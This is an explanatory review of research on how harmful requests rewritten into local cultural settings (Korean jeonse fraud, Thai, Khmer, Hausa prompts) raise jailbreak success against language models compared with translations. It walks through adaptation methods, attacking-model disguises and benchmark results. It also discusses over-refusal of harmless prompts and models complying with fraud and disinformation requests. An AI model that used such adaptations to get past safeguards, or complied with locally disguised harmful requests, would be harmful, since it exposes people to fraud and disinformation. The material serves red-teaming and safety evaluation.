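# Why Harmful Requests Set in a Local Culture Can Get Past Safety Training

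## What does it mean to set a harmful request in a local culture, and why might it get past a model?

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. It can then describe how to commit fraud as fluently as how to cook a dish, so developers add safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Most research on refusal uses English. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of nearly 300 safety publications, more than 90% of which covered only English.

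Harm differs from place to place. Fraudsters exploit a country's own housing and banking systems, and insults draw on a region's own history. Some researchers have begun to rewrite English test prompts to fit another society and check whether models answer the rewritten versions more often. The results are mixed, so any explanation of why local requests get through must also account for the cases where they don't. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) put local names into prompts for seven leading open models (models that anyone can download). On one of the test sets, five of the seven gave harmful answers less often, while Apertus-8B, a small Swiss model, gave them more often.

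### How a model learns to refuse

In its simplest form, safety training is fine-tuning: a further round of training on a small set of chosen examples. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that this training makes smaller as a sum of two parts:

L = α · Σ ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(harmless request, helpful answer)

In ordinary fine-tuning, ℓ is large when the model gives the desired answer a low probability. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the harmful examples count relative to the harmless ones. Training adjusts the model to make refusals more probable after harmful examples and helpful answers more probable after harmless ones. Other methods use preferences instead of a single fixed answer. People or another model compare candidate answers, and training favours the preferred kind.

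A few hundred examples can be enough to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, took models that had gone through only the first phase of training and fine-tuned them on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. When each training refusal opened with a stock apology and then gave reasons, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, complied with only 2% of the harmful requests in each of two standard test sets. But it also answered only 39% of the questions in XSTest, a set of safe questions that contain dangerous-looking words. Researchers call declining a harmless request over-refusal, and it often happens because the request resembles a harmful one.

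The sum above contains no term for harm itself. In the training examples, refusal goes together with harmful intent, but also with whatever words and phrases the harmful requests happen to share. To test whether a model learns to refuse based on such words, Kim and Kim attached the stock apology only to answers whose requests contained the word "shoot", about 51 of the 256. The other answers gave only reasons. The resulting model complied with 72% of harmless "shoot" questions, such as those about taking a photograph, compared with 88% for a model trained only on reasons. Compliance hardly changed on harmless questions about drugs, killing and stealing. It did fall on questions about money, whichever word was paired with the apology, so the effect was not perfectly tied to the chosen word.

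Xue and colleagues studied the same problem using harmless text. They removed the harmful part of each training request and kept the rest, such as a general plea for help with making a video. After fine-tuning with α at 0.2, one model refused 71% of these remainders, up from less than 4%. The researchers then rephrased the remainders in three steps, each further from the training wording, and refusal fell to 45% at the last step. Refusal of harmless text therefore weakened with distance from the training examples, but it is still unknown whether refusal of harmful text weakens in the same way when a request is set in another society.

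### Capability reaches further than safety training

The suspicion that such a request might get past a model goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which studied GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper proposes two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. A model also learns to follow instructions and to continue text plausibly, and a prompt can make these goals conflict with refusal. The second, mismatched generalisation, matters more here. The first phase of training covers a larger and more varied body of text than safety training does, so the model picks up abilities for which it has never seen an example of refusal. A request that relies on such an ability can get a competent answer without triggering any safety behaviour.

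Wei and colleagues found that greater capability could make this worse. GPT-4 could read requests in an unusual text encoding that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not, but it refused them less reliably than the same requests in plain English. Wei and colleagues listed translation into other languages among the cases where the mismatch might appear, and they advised caution about claims that safety training carries over from one language to another. They proposed "safety-capability parity", the principle that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model itself. Without access to the companies' training data, they could confirm their hypothesis only indirectly.

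*Jailbroken* did not test local culture, but the idea extends naturally to it. A model trained on years of Korean newspapers may discuss Korean property crime in detail, while its safety examples cover only American credit-card and mortgage schemes.

### Three depths of adaptation

If an English prompt asks for help defrauding tenants, translating it directly into Korean changes only the language. The Korean prompt still describes an American landlord, listings website and security deposit. Cultural adaptation rewrites the prompt to set it in Korea, and this can be done at three depths.

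With local wording, the scheme stays the same but the request uses the idiom and slang of Korean speakers. With local entities, a Korean city, bank and property website replace the American ones. With a local scenario, the crime itself changes to one that exists only in Korea. For example, under the *jeonse* system, a tenant pays the landlord a large lump-sum deposit, typically in place of monthly rent, and a type of fraud has developed around these deposits. Choi and colleagues point out that nobody would discover this fraud by translating generic English prompts.

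Researchers have adapted prompts at each depth, changing the wording, the entities or the scenario. For wording, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, had native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili correct literal translations and then rephrase them as people in their communities would speak, keeping the harmful intent unchanged. For entities, Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the harmful phrase in an English prompt with a labelled blank, translated the rest, and filled the blank with either a generic term or a real local group, event or institution. For scenarios, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, asked data collectors in Nigeria to write new prompts about local governance, conflicts and social harms, and deliberately did not show them the English test set.

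*CAGE* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) keeps the intent and structure of an English prompt and replaces its content with material from Korean statutes, court decisions and news. The rewriting instructions in *KSAFE-MM* (2026), another Korean test set, call for natural local equivalents with the same intent, tone and length, and for keeping the original prompt where no real adaptation is possible. That last rule is sensible, because forced adaptation easily produces a different request. Akinode and colleagues acknowledge that their own adapted prompts, which contain more names and detail than the English sources, are "not directly equivalent" to them.

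### How researchers count failures

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that receive an answer judged unsafe. A second language model, called a judge model, generally labels the answers. To isolate the effect of culture, researchers build matched pairs of prompts from the same source request that are meant to differ in only one respect. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 24 of 200 direct translations and to 38 of the 200 matching adapted versions. The ASRs are 12% and 19%, a gap of 7 percentage points. The relative rise is 58%, which makes the same gap look larger. Researchers also test harmless versions of the prompts, because a model that refused everything would have an ASR of 0% but be useless. If the model refuses 10 of 200 harmless prompts, its over-refusal rate is 5%.

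Good pairs of prompts are hard to make. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) notes that translating a whole prompt changes the language of every component, including the instruction and the harmful content, so if the answer changes, we can't tell which component mattered.

A low attack success rate (ASR) can also hide a sharp drop in refusals. Akinode and colleagues sort answers into jailbroken, refused and deflected, where deflected answers are off-target replies that often come from failing to understand the prompt. When the prompts were in African languages instead of English, the ASR of GPT-3.5, an old model, barely changed, going from 39.9% to 38.1%. But its refusal rate fell from 56.3% to 17.8%, and its deflection rate rose from 3.8% to 44.1%. Someone who looked only at the ASR would conclude that safety had carried over, even though off-target replies had replaced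 most of the refusals.

Papers also define the ASR differently. Choi and colleagues count partial or indirect guidance as a success. Xue and colleagues count any response without stock refusal phrases, even nonsense. Percentages from different papers therefore don't compare well, and differences within one paper are more reliable.

### Why a local version might get through

According to the surface-cue explanation, refusal depends on words, names and phrasings that are common in English safety data and absent from local versions. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) lists several benchmarks in which models refuse safe prompts that contain unsafe-looking words. Kim and Kim's experiments show that training can create this habit and that different training can reduce it. When they dropped the stock apology and trained on reasons alone, the same Llama model answered 71% of the harmless XSTest questions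 instead of 39%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test set and rose from 2% to 6% on the other. These results show that alarming words can be enough to trigger refusal, but leave open whether refusal needs them. A harmful local request with none of the usual words tests whether it does.

In the recognition explanation, the failure happens earlier, when the model does not identify the local request as harmful. For example, it may lack the background knowledge to identify a regional word as a slur. Neuwinger and colleagues argue that recognizing harms particular to one culture depends on broad knowledge, which skill carried over from English cannot supply. This failure is narrower than not understanding the request at all, since a model that doesn't understand a request tends to deflect it.

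A model might instead represent the harm internally without this triggering a refusal. This explanation comes from work on activations, the lists of numbers that represent a piece of text at a given layer of a model. Oppong and colleagues found that literal and localised prompts had very similar activations in several small models, yet most of the models retained under a tenth of the signal that goes with refusal in English. They suggest that the models encode the concepts "without routing them to safety mechanisms". That goes beyond what they measured, since two versions of a prompt can have similar activations even if the model represents neither as harmful.

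Under the policy explanation, the model works as intended, but the developer's rules may not treat the local harm as something to refuse. Kim, Lim and colleagues give the example of flag burning, which is protected speech in one country and a crime in another, so a single worldwide rule will not fit both. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use datasets for red teaming (testing a model with hostile prompts). They argue that these datasets define what counts as harm, and note that institutions in the Global North create most of them, largely with English prompts. Their evidence concerns test data more than developers' written rules, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

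Part of the gap may come from how it is measured. Choi and colleagues' judge model agreed with human annotators on 82.9% of 700 answers, so a gap of a few points could come from the judge if it makes more errors on one version. Akinode and colleagues found that agreement dropped in lower-resource languages, which have little text available for training. The harm labels can also be inaccurate. Neuwinger and colleagues gave each localised prompt the label of its English source, though naming a real extremist group can make a request more severe.

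Other artefacts make models look safer than they are. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), a fixed limit on answer length cut off more of the non-English answers, because other scripts need more tokens (the fragments a model divides text into), and truncated answers score as less harmful. Such artefacts do not explain every low score, however. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) compares English and Korean prompts and reports lower harm scores in Korean. Its checks suggest that judge error is an unlikely cause and that answer length and refusal rates account for only part of the drop.

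The explanations lead to different predictions when an experimenter changes one thing at a time and holds the harm constant. For the last column, experimenters often use the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts.

| Explanation | Remove the alarming words | Swap in local entities | Change only the language | Inspect the activations |
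|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface cue | Refusal falls, even in English | Refusal falls if the old names were themselves cues | Refusal falls where the translated words have no learned link to it | The refusal signal follows the words, in harmless prompts too |
| Recognition | Little change while the harm stays obvious | Refusal falls for names the model does not know | Refusal falls only as far as understanding does | Harmful and harmless local prompts look alike |
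| Connection | Little change in a familiar English setting | Refusal can fall although the model can explain the harm | Refusal can fall despite good understanding | Harmful prompts stand apart from harmless ones, but the refusal signal is weak |
| Policy | No change while the same rule applies | Refusal changes only if the swap takes the request outside the rule | No change | The harm may be visible, with no refusal signal |
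| Measurement | The gap shrinks under human judges | The gap shrinks once severity and length match | The gap shrinks with native-speaker judges and longer answer limits | No difference that matches the gap in scores |

Several cells overlap, which limits what any single experiment can show. If a model refuses less often after an entity swap, the first three explanations fit about equally well. Asking the model separately whether the local practice is harmful helps, since a correct answer is evidence against the recognition explanation. Activations alone will not separate the connection and policy explanations, because a model that has learned to answer a request could look the same inside as one that fails to link it to refusal. Researchers would have to check the developer's written rules to tell them apart. More than one explanation can also apply to the same model, which might miss a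 slur because it lacks the knowledge and let a housing fraud through because the wording is unfamiliar.

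## How are harms particular to one society identified and catalogued?

Most of the prompts available for testing models are in English. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets published up to December 2024 and found that 113, or 78.5%, were only in English. Ten others were only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one each. Choi and colleagues give a higher figure for English, more than 90%, which they attribute to *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* by Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), a survey of publications instead of datasets.

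Researchers also reuse these prompts. Of the 59 datasets that appeared in 2024, 34 took some or all of their material from older ones, along with the older definitions of harm. Ten of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had reused an existing dataset, and such practitioners often kept its categories without questioning them. One practitioner considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category of a published taxonomy, but such a dataset can still lack harms that the taxonomy omits.

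In *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) scored 27 safety test sets on how local their lists of harms are. A test set scored 0 if it applied a Western list everywhere, 1 if it added local harms to a Western list, and 2 if it derived its list from the society itself. The average was 0.81. IndoSafety, an Indonesian test set, has seven categories specific to Indonesia that do not fit into two widely used Western taxonomies, including regional separatism and misreadings of Pancasila, the state's founding philosophy.

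### Local content in an English mould

Kim and colleagues started with existing English prompts and replaced their contents. They first drew on earlier taxonomies and test sets to define 12 categories of harm and 53 narrower types. They collected prompts from six English test sets and had six language models assign each prompt to a type. They kept only the prompts on which all six models agreed, and people checked the resulting labels.

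Next, the researchers reduced each prompt to slots, the pieces of meaning that make up a request of that type. A request for help with a crime must have an act and a target, while a method and a condition are optional. A discriminatory request needs a target group and an attribute. The researchers decided which slots were essential by reading the usage policies of companies such as OpenAI and Meta, along with more than 100 prompts per category. In one of their examples, a rumour that world leaders colonised Mars in 2023 becomes a template with one blank for a fake event and another for a time.

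The researchers then filled the slots with Korean material. For crimes and privacy violations, they searched statutes, enforcement decrees and court decisions. For hate and toxic language, where the targets change quickly, an automated pipeline collected the topics that drew the most engagement on news portals and in online communities. After a quick check to remove advertisements and other noise, a language model used the slots, the Korean material and a few worked examples to write each new question in Korean. The twelve categories contain 8,161 questions in total.

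This method is fast, and it keeps the request's structure fairly constant, which helps when comparing the request with a translation. *Jeonse* fraud fits easily, with a tenant as the target and a false property record as the means. But every question is still based on an English one, so the method is better at finding local forms of known harms than at finding harms that no English prompt resembles.

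Automatic adaptation also makes many mistakes. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contains 45,000 entries in 12 languages, drawn from translated, culturally adapted and native text. The adapted entries began as machine translations of English prompts. A language model rated how well each translation fitted the local setting and kept the harmful intent, a model rewrote those rated too low, and people then reviewed the output. In random samples, plain translation by a language model had errors in 71% of the Bengali prompts and 36% of the Malay ones. The full procedure reduced these rates to 12% and 3%. A study that skips the human review may therefore be testing how a model handles garbled requests.

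The native part of *LinguaSafe* has a different weakness. Its text comes from forums, social media and native speakers, but two automatic classifiers filtered it for harmful content. If neither classifier flags a regional insult, the insult drops out of the test set, even though a local test needs such items.

Vulnerability scores, where lower is safer, vary a good deal between languages with similar amounts of text online. Ning and colleagues put Thai and Hungarian in the same resource band, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scored about 6 in Thai and 28 in Hungarian, compared with 14 in English. Each language has some prompts of its own, so part of the difference may come from the prompts rather than the model.

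### Harms found in the country itself

Choi and colleagues catalogue harms by country. They cover ten country-language pairs and sort harms into five categories, such as criminal activities and socioeconomic conflicts. Each category has five subcategories shared by every country, such as voice phishing, and five specific to each country, such as *jeonse* fraud, for a total of 25 shared and 25 local subcategories per country.

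A language model with web search proposes ten local harms per category, drawing on the country's laws, social conflicts and documented incidents. A second model checks them against five criteria, and the two models repeat this up to three times to collect seven valid candidates. Two native speakers rate these independently, and the five with the best average rank enter the catalogue. For each subcategory, a model writes 16 requests, another model keeps four, and the native speakers choose three, which makes 150 requests per country. Requests in the shared subcategories also get local detail, so a phishing request might involve a local bank or messaging app.

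In the last step, an attacking model disguises each request, tries the disguises on three other models, and keeps one that works on each. The final set has 450 disguised prompts per country. Because the procedure keeps only attacks that have already worked on some model, the attack success rates do not measure how often a plain local request would get through.

The native speakers had all lived in their country for at least 15 years and held a university degree, and half of them were co-authors. They agreed on 93% to 98% of the yes-or-no decisions about candidate harms, but only moderately on how to rank those harms. That suggests people can more easily agree on whether something is a real local harm than on which harms matter most. Only two graduates represent a country as varied as India, and they choose from a list that a model compiles using web searches, so they never see the harms those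 searches miss.

*ThaiSafetyBench* (Ukarapol, Chukamphaeng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,954 prompts in Thai. Of these, 48.1% were translated from an English test set and then corrected by native speakers, 19.2% came from an existing Thai safety dataset, and 32.7% are new. The researchers describe the last two groups, which make up 51.9% of the prompts, as grounded in Thai culture.

The new prompts came from three sources. Grok 3, a model from xAI, wrote requests containing Thai slang, personal names and company names, which expert annotators then checked. Templates turned false stories recorded by Thailand's Anti-Fake News Center into requests to spread them. Annotators also went through an official handbook of Thai manners and wrote requests that break its rules.

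The researchers added a socio-cultural area to an English taxonomy for specifically Thai material. The new area covers border issues, cultural destruction, COVID-19, the monarchy and misbehaviour. These topics differ greatly in severity, so a single ASR for the whole area combines results on bad manners with results on territorial disputes. The judge models label each answer only as harmful or not, so the evaluation doesn't distinguish levels of severity either.

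Disinformation depends on place even more than fraud does, since a false story about an Indian politician may mean nothing to readers in Ohio. Cuevas, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *Anecdoctoring*, therefore built their prompts from 9,815 fact-checkers' articles on false or misleading claims, published between 2022 and 2024 in English and Spanish for the United States and in English and Hindi for India. An algorithm grouped similar claims into 501 recurring narratives. For each narrative, a language model made a knowledge graph, a map of the people, places and events in the story and the links between them. An attacking model used the graph to write a request for a misleading social media post, and a researcher who knew the language and culture reviewed the request.

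When the researchers pooled all the claims and sorted them into groups, 95% of the groups drew most of their claims from a single language and country. Even claims in American and Indian English fell mostly into separate groups. An English test set can therefore miss false stories from other English-speaking countries, as well as those in other languages.

Several models complied with more than 80% of these requests in all four settings. Meta's Llama models resisted the Spanish requests better than the English ones, so compliance was not always higher in the less common language. The method works only where fact-checkers are active, and the setting for Spanish in the United States yielded just 646 articles.

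### Rules instead of requests

A catalogue can also start from what a society permits. For *SafeWorld*, Yin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, for 100 cultural and legal guidelines for each of the 50 most populous countries. Models with access to web sources and annotators from different parts of the world then checked the list. The researchers repeated the process for regions and ethnic groups, and ended up with 7,447 cultural norms and 6,652 public policies.

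Refusal is the expected response to about one in six of the 2,342 test queries built on this database. In some of the others, the user describes a situation that already breaks a local rule and asks an ordinary question about it. For example, a green hat is a harmless present in many countries but an insult in China, and a good answer to someone wrapping one for a Chinese friend would point this out. Other queries name no country, and the model should mention the places where the behaviour would cause trouble. Where the user is following the rules, the model should just help.

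GPT-4-turbo had supplied the guidelines from its own knowledge, yet it did poorly on queries that touched on them only indirectly. It also gave the right type of response less often than some open models. A model can evidently state a rule without applying it, as the connection explanation predicts, although here the failures were mostly in giving advice rather than in refusing.

The researchers then trained a small open model on pairs of good and bad answers. Each bad answer got either the rule or the type of response wrong, but not both. The trained model beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's newer model, on all three of the researchers' measures. Its training queries came from the same database as the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well it handles rules outside that database.

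### Who decides what counts as harm

Someone has to choose what goes into any catalogue of harms, and practitioners interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues described some of these choices. A researcher in Israel building a dataset on stigmas kept only those that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Another practitioner favoured prompts about illegal acts over prompts about fake celebrity news, which seemed less severe. A foreign researcher working in South Korea could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in their home country was different. One practitioner working on hate speech stressed that a multilingual test does not necessarily cover multiple cultures.

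All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields specifically on red teaming. One thought scholars in the humanities and social sciences would be more sensitive to certain ideas. Only three of the 22 came from industry, so the interviews cover academic datasets better than companies' private ones.

Local reviewers do not always agree with each other. When Cuevas and colleagues had people check the judge model's scores, agreement was nearly perfect for the American material but only moderate for the Indian material. One of the two Indian reviewers was much less likely to call an answer a policy violation. The policies were OpenAI's and Meta's, so American companies defined what counted as a violation, even though the false stories came from local fact-checkers.

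Government regulation can also affect which prompts are published. Ukarapol and colleagues define their monarchy category as content that risks offending or destabilising reverence for the monarchy. They left it out of the public release of 1,889 prompts to comply with Thai regulations. They do not say which regulations, but Thailand has a law against lèse-majesté, the offence of insulting a monarch.

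The 65 missing prompts are 3.3% of the full set, so leaving them out can move the overall ASR by at most 3.3 percentage points. But they make up about 6% of the roughly 1,014 prompts grounded in Thai culture, so their absence could affect a comparison between Thai and general prompts. Researchers who have only the public release cannot check whether it does.

### Local law or a universal standard

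The monarchy category raises the question of whether a test should count it as a failure of safety training when a model writes a satirical poem about the monarchy for a Thai user. This is harder to answer than what a given society considers harmful, because mocking a king is ordinary political speech in many countries.

One argument for going by local law is that it binds both the user and the company. Yin and colleagues warn that models that ignore local rules create legal risks for services operating in the country. Law is also easier to check than opinion, since an annotator can look up a statute or a court decision. Kim and colleagues relied on legal sources for the categories with clear definitions. Local law also has some democratic appeal, at least where voters can change it, because the alternative may be a rule written by a foreign company.

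But a law can itself be unjust, and Yin and colleagues do not allow for this when they define legal safety as following the policies that governments enact. Their test even expects a refusal when a user asks for a comparison of legal systems. By that standard, a student who asked whether one country's speech laws are better than another's should get no direct answer. The definition is also hard to apply in practice, because laws differ within countries, as the rules on slaughtering cows do between Indian states, and the language of a request does not reveal where its author lives.

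Supporters of a universal standard can point out that most catalogued harms are wrong for reasons that have little to do with nationality. *Jeonse* fraud exists only in Korea, but it is still a way of stealing people's savings. Mustafa and Wu similarly hold that local differences in how harm is expressed do not make harm itself culturally relative. On this view, a model needs local knowledge to recognise the fraud, but it doesn't need a specifically Korean morality to refuse it. A common standard also lets researchers compare countries and protects people who criticise their rulers.

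The weak point of a universal standard is who writes it. The lists of harms that developers now apply worldwide come largely from Western policy settings, and research that Mustafa and Wu cite found that people in different countries rate the severity of harms differently. This is a reason to improve the lists, but it does not show that a chatbot should enforce every national law. The universal standard seems the better guide to when a model should refuse, though the user often needs to hear about local law.

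Some catalogues already reflect that distinction. Choi and colleagues cover lèse-majesté and blasphemy laws in a test of cultural awareness, separate from their set of disguised attacks. In this test, the sensitive point is a minor detail in an everyday request, and the score is the share of relevant answers that explicitly point it out. A model that helps with the request can still get full credit if it warns about the law. The Aya red-teaming dataset instead labels each harmful prompt "global" or "local", which at least lets researchers report the two groups separately.

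Ning and colleagues use degrees of severity. In one of their tests, a model has to pick out harmful items, and each item counts as harmful with the weight

w = 1 − α · k / 3

where k is the number of levels below the most severe. They set α to 0.6. Severe crimes then count fully, medium risks and universally acknowledged toxic content count 0.8, and controversial issues count 0.6. Harmless items, at the bottom level, count zero. This softens the disagreement but does not settle it, since someone still has to decide whether a joke about a king is controversial or harmless.

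The same answer can count as a safety failure under one standard and as acceptable under another. Suppose a test has 100 prompts, 80 about fraud and 20 asking for criticism of a monarch, and a model refuses all the fraud prompts and answers the rest. Under local law, its attack success rate is 20%. Under a universal standard that protects such criticism, the rate is zero, and a model that refused all 100 prompts would have an over-refusal rate of 100% on the 20 legitimate requests. An "unsafe" answer to a fraud prompt is therefore much better evidence that a local setting got past safety training than an "unsafe" answer about a king or a religion, which the developer may never have wanted the model to refuse.

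## Do culturally adapted requests succeed more often than translated ones?

Culturally adapted requests usually succeed more often than translated ones in experiments that derive both from the same English prompt. Adaptation has raised the attack success rate (ASR) by about 3 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model and the language. However, *ROK-FORTRESS*, which compares English with Korean, found the opposite. It is harder to show that the local setting causes the rise, because adapting a prompt often changes other things too, such as whom it targets and how serious the harm is.

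### The same English prompts in four languages

Choi, Lim and Kim (2026), in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, compared translated and culturally adapted requests in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. In each language they built 500 matched pairs of prompts across 12 categories of harm. One prompt in each pair was a direct translation of an English source prompt. The other was adapted using the slot-filling method of *CAGE*, which keeps the structure of a request and fills it with local material. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both versions, and local experts reviewed the adapted ones for naturalness and faithfulness to the original intent.

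Four small open models answered every prompt: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Korean company LG's EXAONE-3.5-7.8B. The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the answers, counting an attack as successful if the answer broke the rules for the prompt's category. The table gives the ASR in per cent, first for translated and then for adapted prompts.

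| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | Gemma-3-12B | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 49.0 → 51.8 (+2.8) | 22.2 → 30.6 (+8.4) | 25.4 → 35.8 (+10.4) | 19.6 → 34.4 (+14.8) | 29.1 → 38.2 (+9.1) |
| Japanese | 37.6 → 44.7 (+7.1) | 17.8 → 23.0 (+5.2) | 35.4 → 46.4 (+11.0) | 12.8 → 21.0 (+8.2) | 25.9 → 33.8 (+7.9) |
| Thai | 38.5 → 49.3 (+10.8) | 24.4 → 33.5 (+9.1) | 58.9 → 68.2 (+9.3) | 22.0 → 40.2 (+18.2) | 36.0 → 47.8 (+11.8) |
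| Khmer | 59.8 → 65.8 (+6.0) | 62.7 → 69.6 (+6.9) | 68.2 → 70.8 (+2.6) | 15.6 → 34.2 (+18.6) | 51.6 → 60.1 (+8.5) |

Culturally adapted prompts had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than translated ones in all 16 combinations of language and model. The ASR rose by 9.3 points on average, from about 36% to 45%. The average rise differed by no more than four points between the four languages, but it differed more between models. Gemma was the safest model on translated prompts in every language, yet it had the largest average rise, about 15 points, and its ASR in Khmer more than doubled. Testing only with translated prompts would therefore have led a developer to overestimate Gemma's safety the most. The other three models already gave unsafe answers to about 60% or more of the translated Khmer prompts, which left less room for a rise.

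The paper gives no margins of error. With 500 prompts in each condition, chance could produce a gap of about six points either way, if the two sets are treated as independent samples. The smallest rises, of 2.6 and 2.8 points, are therefore weak evidence by themselves. The 16 results are also not fully independent, because all four models answered the same prompts, so a batch of odd translations could shift the results for all of them. Still, most of the rises are too large to be explained by chance, and they occur across four languages.

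### Results by type of harm

Averaged over the four models, the ASR rose in 44 of the 48 combinations of language and harm category. For privacy violations, it rose by a similar amount in every language, between 10.3 and 14.5 points, which the researchers attribute to social media and messaging platforms that work similarly in all four countries. Other categories varied widely. For illegal activities, the ASR rose by 21.3 points in Korean, where the researchers point to crimes such as deepfakes and rental fraud, but fell by 9.2 points in Khmer and 1.5 in Japanese.

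The largest fall, 15.5 points, was in Korean misinformation. If the categories are about equal in size, each has only about 42 prompts per language, so the smaller falls, such as the 3.0 points for Korean requests about organisations' confidential information, could easily be chance. The 15.5-point fall is less likely to be, and the researchers do not explain it. Weak adaptation may be part of the reason, since the adapted misinformation prompts scored 3.60 out of 5 for how well they fitted their intended category, the lowest score for adapted prompts in any Korean category. But the translated misinformation prompts scored even lower, at 2.90, so this can't be the whole explanation. In Thai, misinformation had the largest rise of any category, 20.3 points, which suggests that the cause is in the Korean material rather than in misinformation generally.

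### How much local detail does it take?

Kim and colleagues had earlier compared four ways of producing Korean prompts, with 1,200 prompts for each. They tested direct translation, their own method, fixed templates filled with Korean places and names, and adaptation by GPT-4.1, which was given the English prompts but no extra information about Korea. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, for requests without any added disguise.

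| Model | Direct translation | Local names in fixed templates | Adapted from GPT-4.1's own knowledge | Adapted with Korean laws, cases and news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 31.9 | 32.4 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.6 | 16.6 | 18.5 | 25.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.6 | 9.3 | 9.8 | 20.1 |
| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 11.9 | 13.9 | 18.1 | 23.1 |

The full method produced the highest ASR on every model, between 5.5 and 15.6 points above direct translation. Putting local names into fixed templates raised the ASR by only 2 to 4 points on three models and lowered it by about 5 on Gemma-2. The drop fits Neuwinger and colleagues' finding that local names often made open models safer. Most of the full method's gain therefore seems to come from deeper changes to the scenario, although the rigid templates may also have made the requests sound artificial.

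Llama, Qwen and EXAONE appear in both studies, so their results can be roughly compared. For Llama, the gap between translated and adapted Korean prompts was 15.6 points in *CAGE* but only 2.8 in the four-language study, mainly because its ASR on translated prompts was 28.2% in the first and 49.0% in the second. Kim and colleagues translated English prompts that they had first rewritten to make them more complete, while Choi, Lim and Kim describe translating the source prompts directly. That may account for part of the difference, and it means that the size of the gap depends heavily on the English text chosen for comparison. The studies are also not independent, since both come from the AI safety team of Datumo, a company in Seoul, and share authors, a list of harms and a judge model.

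Kim and colleagues also made 600 adapted prompts in Khmer and compared them with direct translations. The attack success rate against Gemma-3-12B was higher for the adapted prompts in all 12 categories, and the average over the categories rose from 9.5% to 23.5%. The biggest increase, from 2.7% to 35.1%, was for security threats, a category that includes cyberattacks and weapons.

### Thai prompts and Korean images

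Ukarapol and colleagues tested 24 models in Thai, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, two leading commercial models in 2025. They report that prompts grounded in Thai culture consistently succeeded more often than general ones, but they show the gap only in a chart and do not state its size. They used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. Gemini generally gave lower attack success rates, but the two judges ranked the models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.974. Extra training on Thai or Southeast Asian text lowered the attack success rate for some models and raised it for others.

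Both groups of prompts are in Thai, so a change of language can't explain the gap. But the cultural prompts cover different subjects, such as bad manners and the monarchy, so the two groups are not matched pairs. A model that helped with a breach of etiquette but refused to help with a robbery could have a higher attack success rate (ASR) on the cultural prompts even if it understood Thai culture perfectly.

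*KSAFE-MM* extends the comparison to prompts that combine text with an image. The ASR was 29.4% on an English test set and 38.2% on a culturally adapted Korean version, but the two versions differ in language as well as setting. In a fairer test, both versions were in Korean and used about a sixth of the test set's sentences. On these, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model that can read images, had an ASR of 37.4% with translated prompts and 40.1% with adapted ones.

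That rise of 2.7 points is much smaller than most in the text-only studies, perhaps partly because the Korean researchers adapted less. They only replaced cultural references already in the English prompts, whereas the *CAGE* method adds local material to every prompt. The result also comes from a single model.

*KSAFE-MM* has a separate set of prompts built from Korean social issues. ASR on this set averaged 30.9% across 12 models, lower than the 37.9% on the general set, even though most of its prompts disguise their intent. The researchers decline to attribute this difference to culture, because the two sets differ in their topics, images and sentence templates. The same caution applies to the Thai gap, where the culture-specific prompts had the higher ASR.

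### African prompts without a translated twin

Two African studies used prompts about local harms but did not test generic versions of them. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) prepared 60 requests about threats in Nigeria, such as online fraud, locally made firearms, exam cheating and electoral interference, and native speakers wrote Hausa versions. When the requests were direct and in the present tense, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe answers to 38% of them in English and 70% in Hausa. The other two models gave fewer unsafe answers in Hausa than in English. The rate fell from 60% to 52% for Claude 4.5 Opus and from 73% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, differences of only five and four prompts out of 60.

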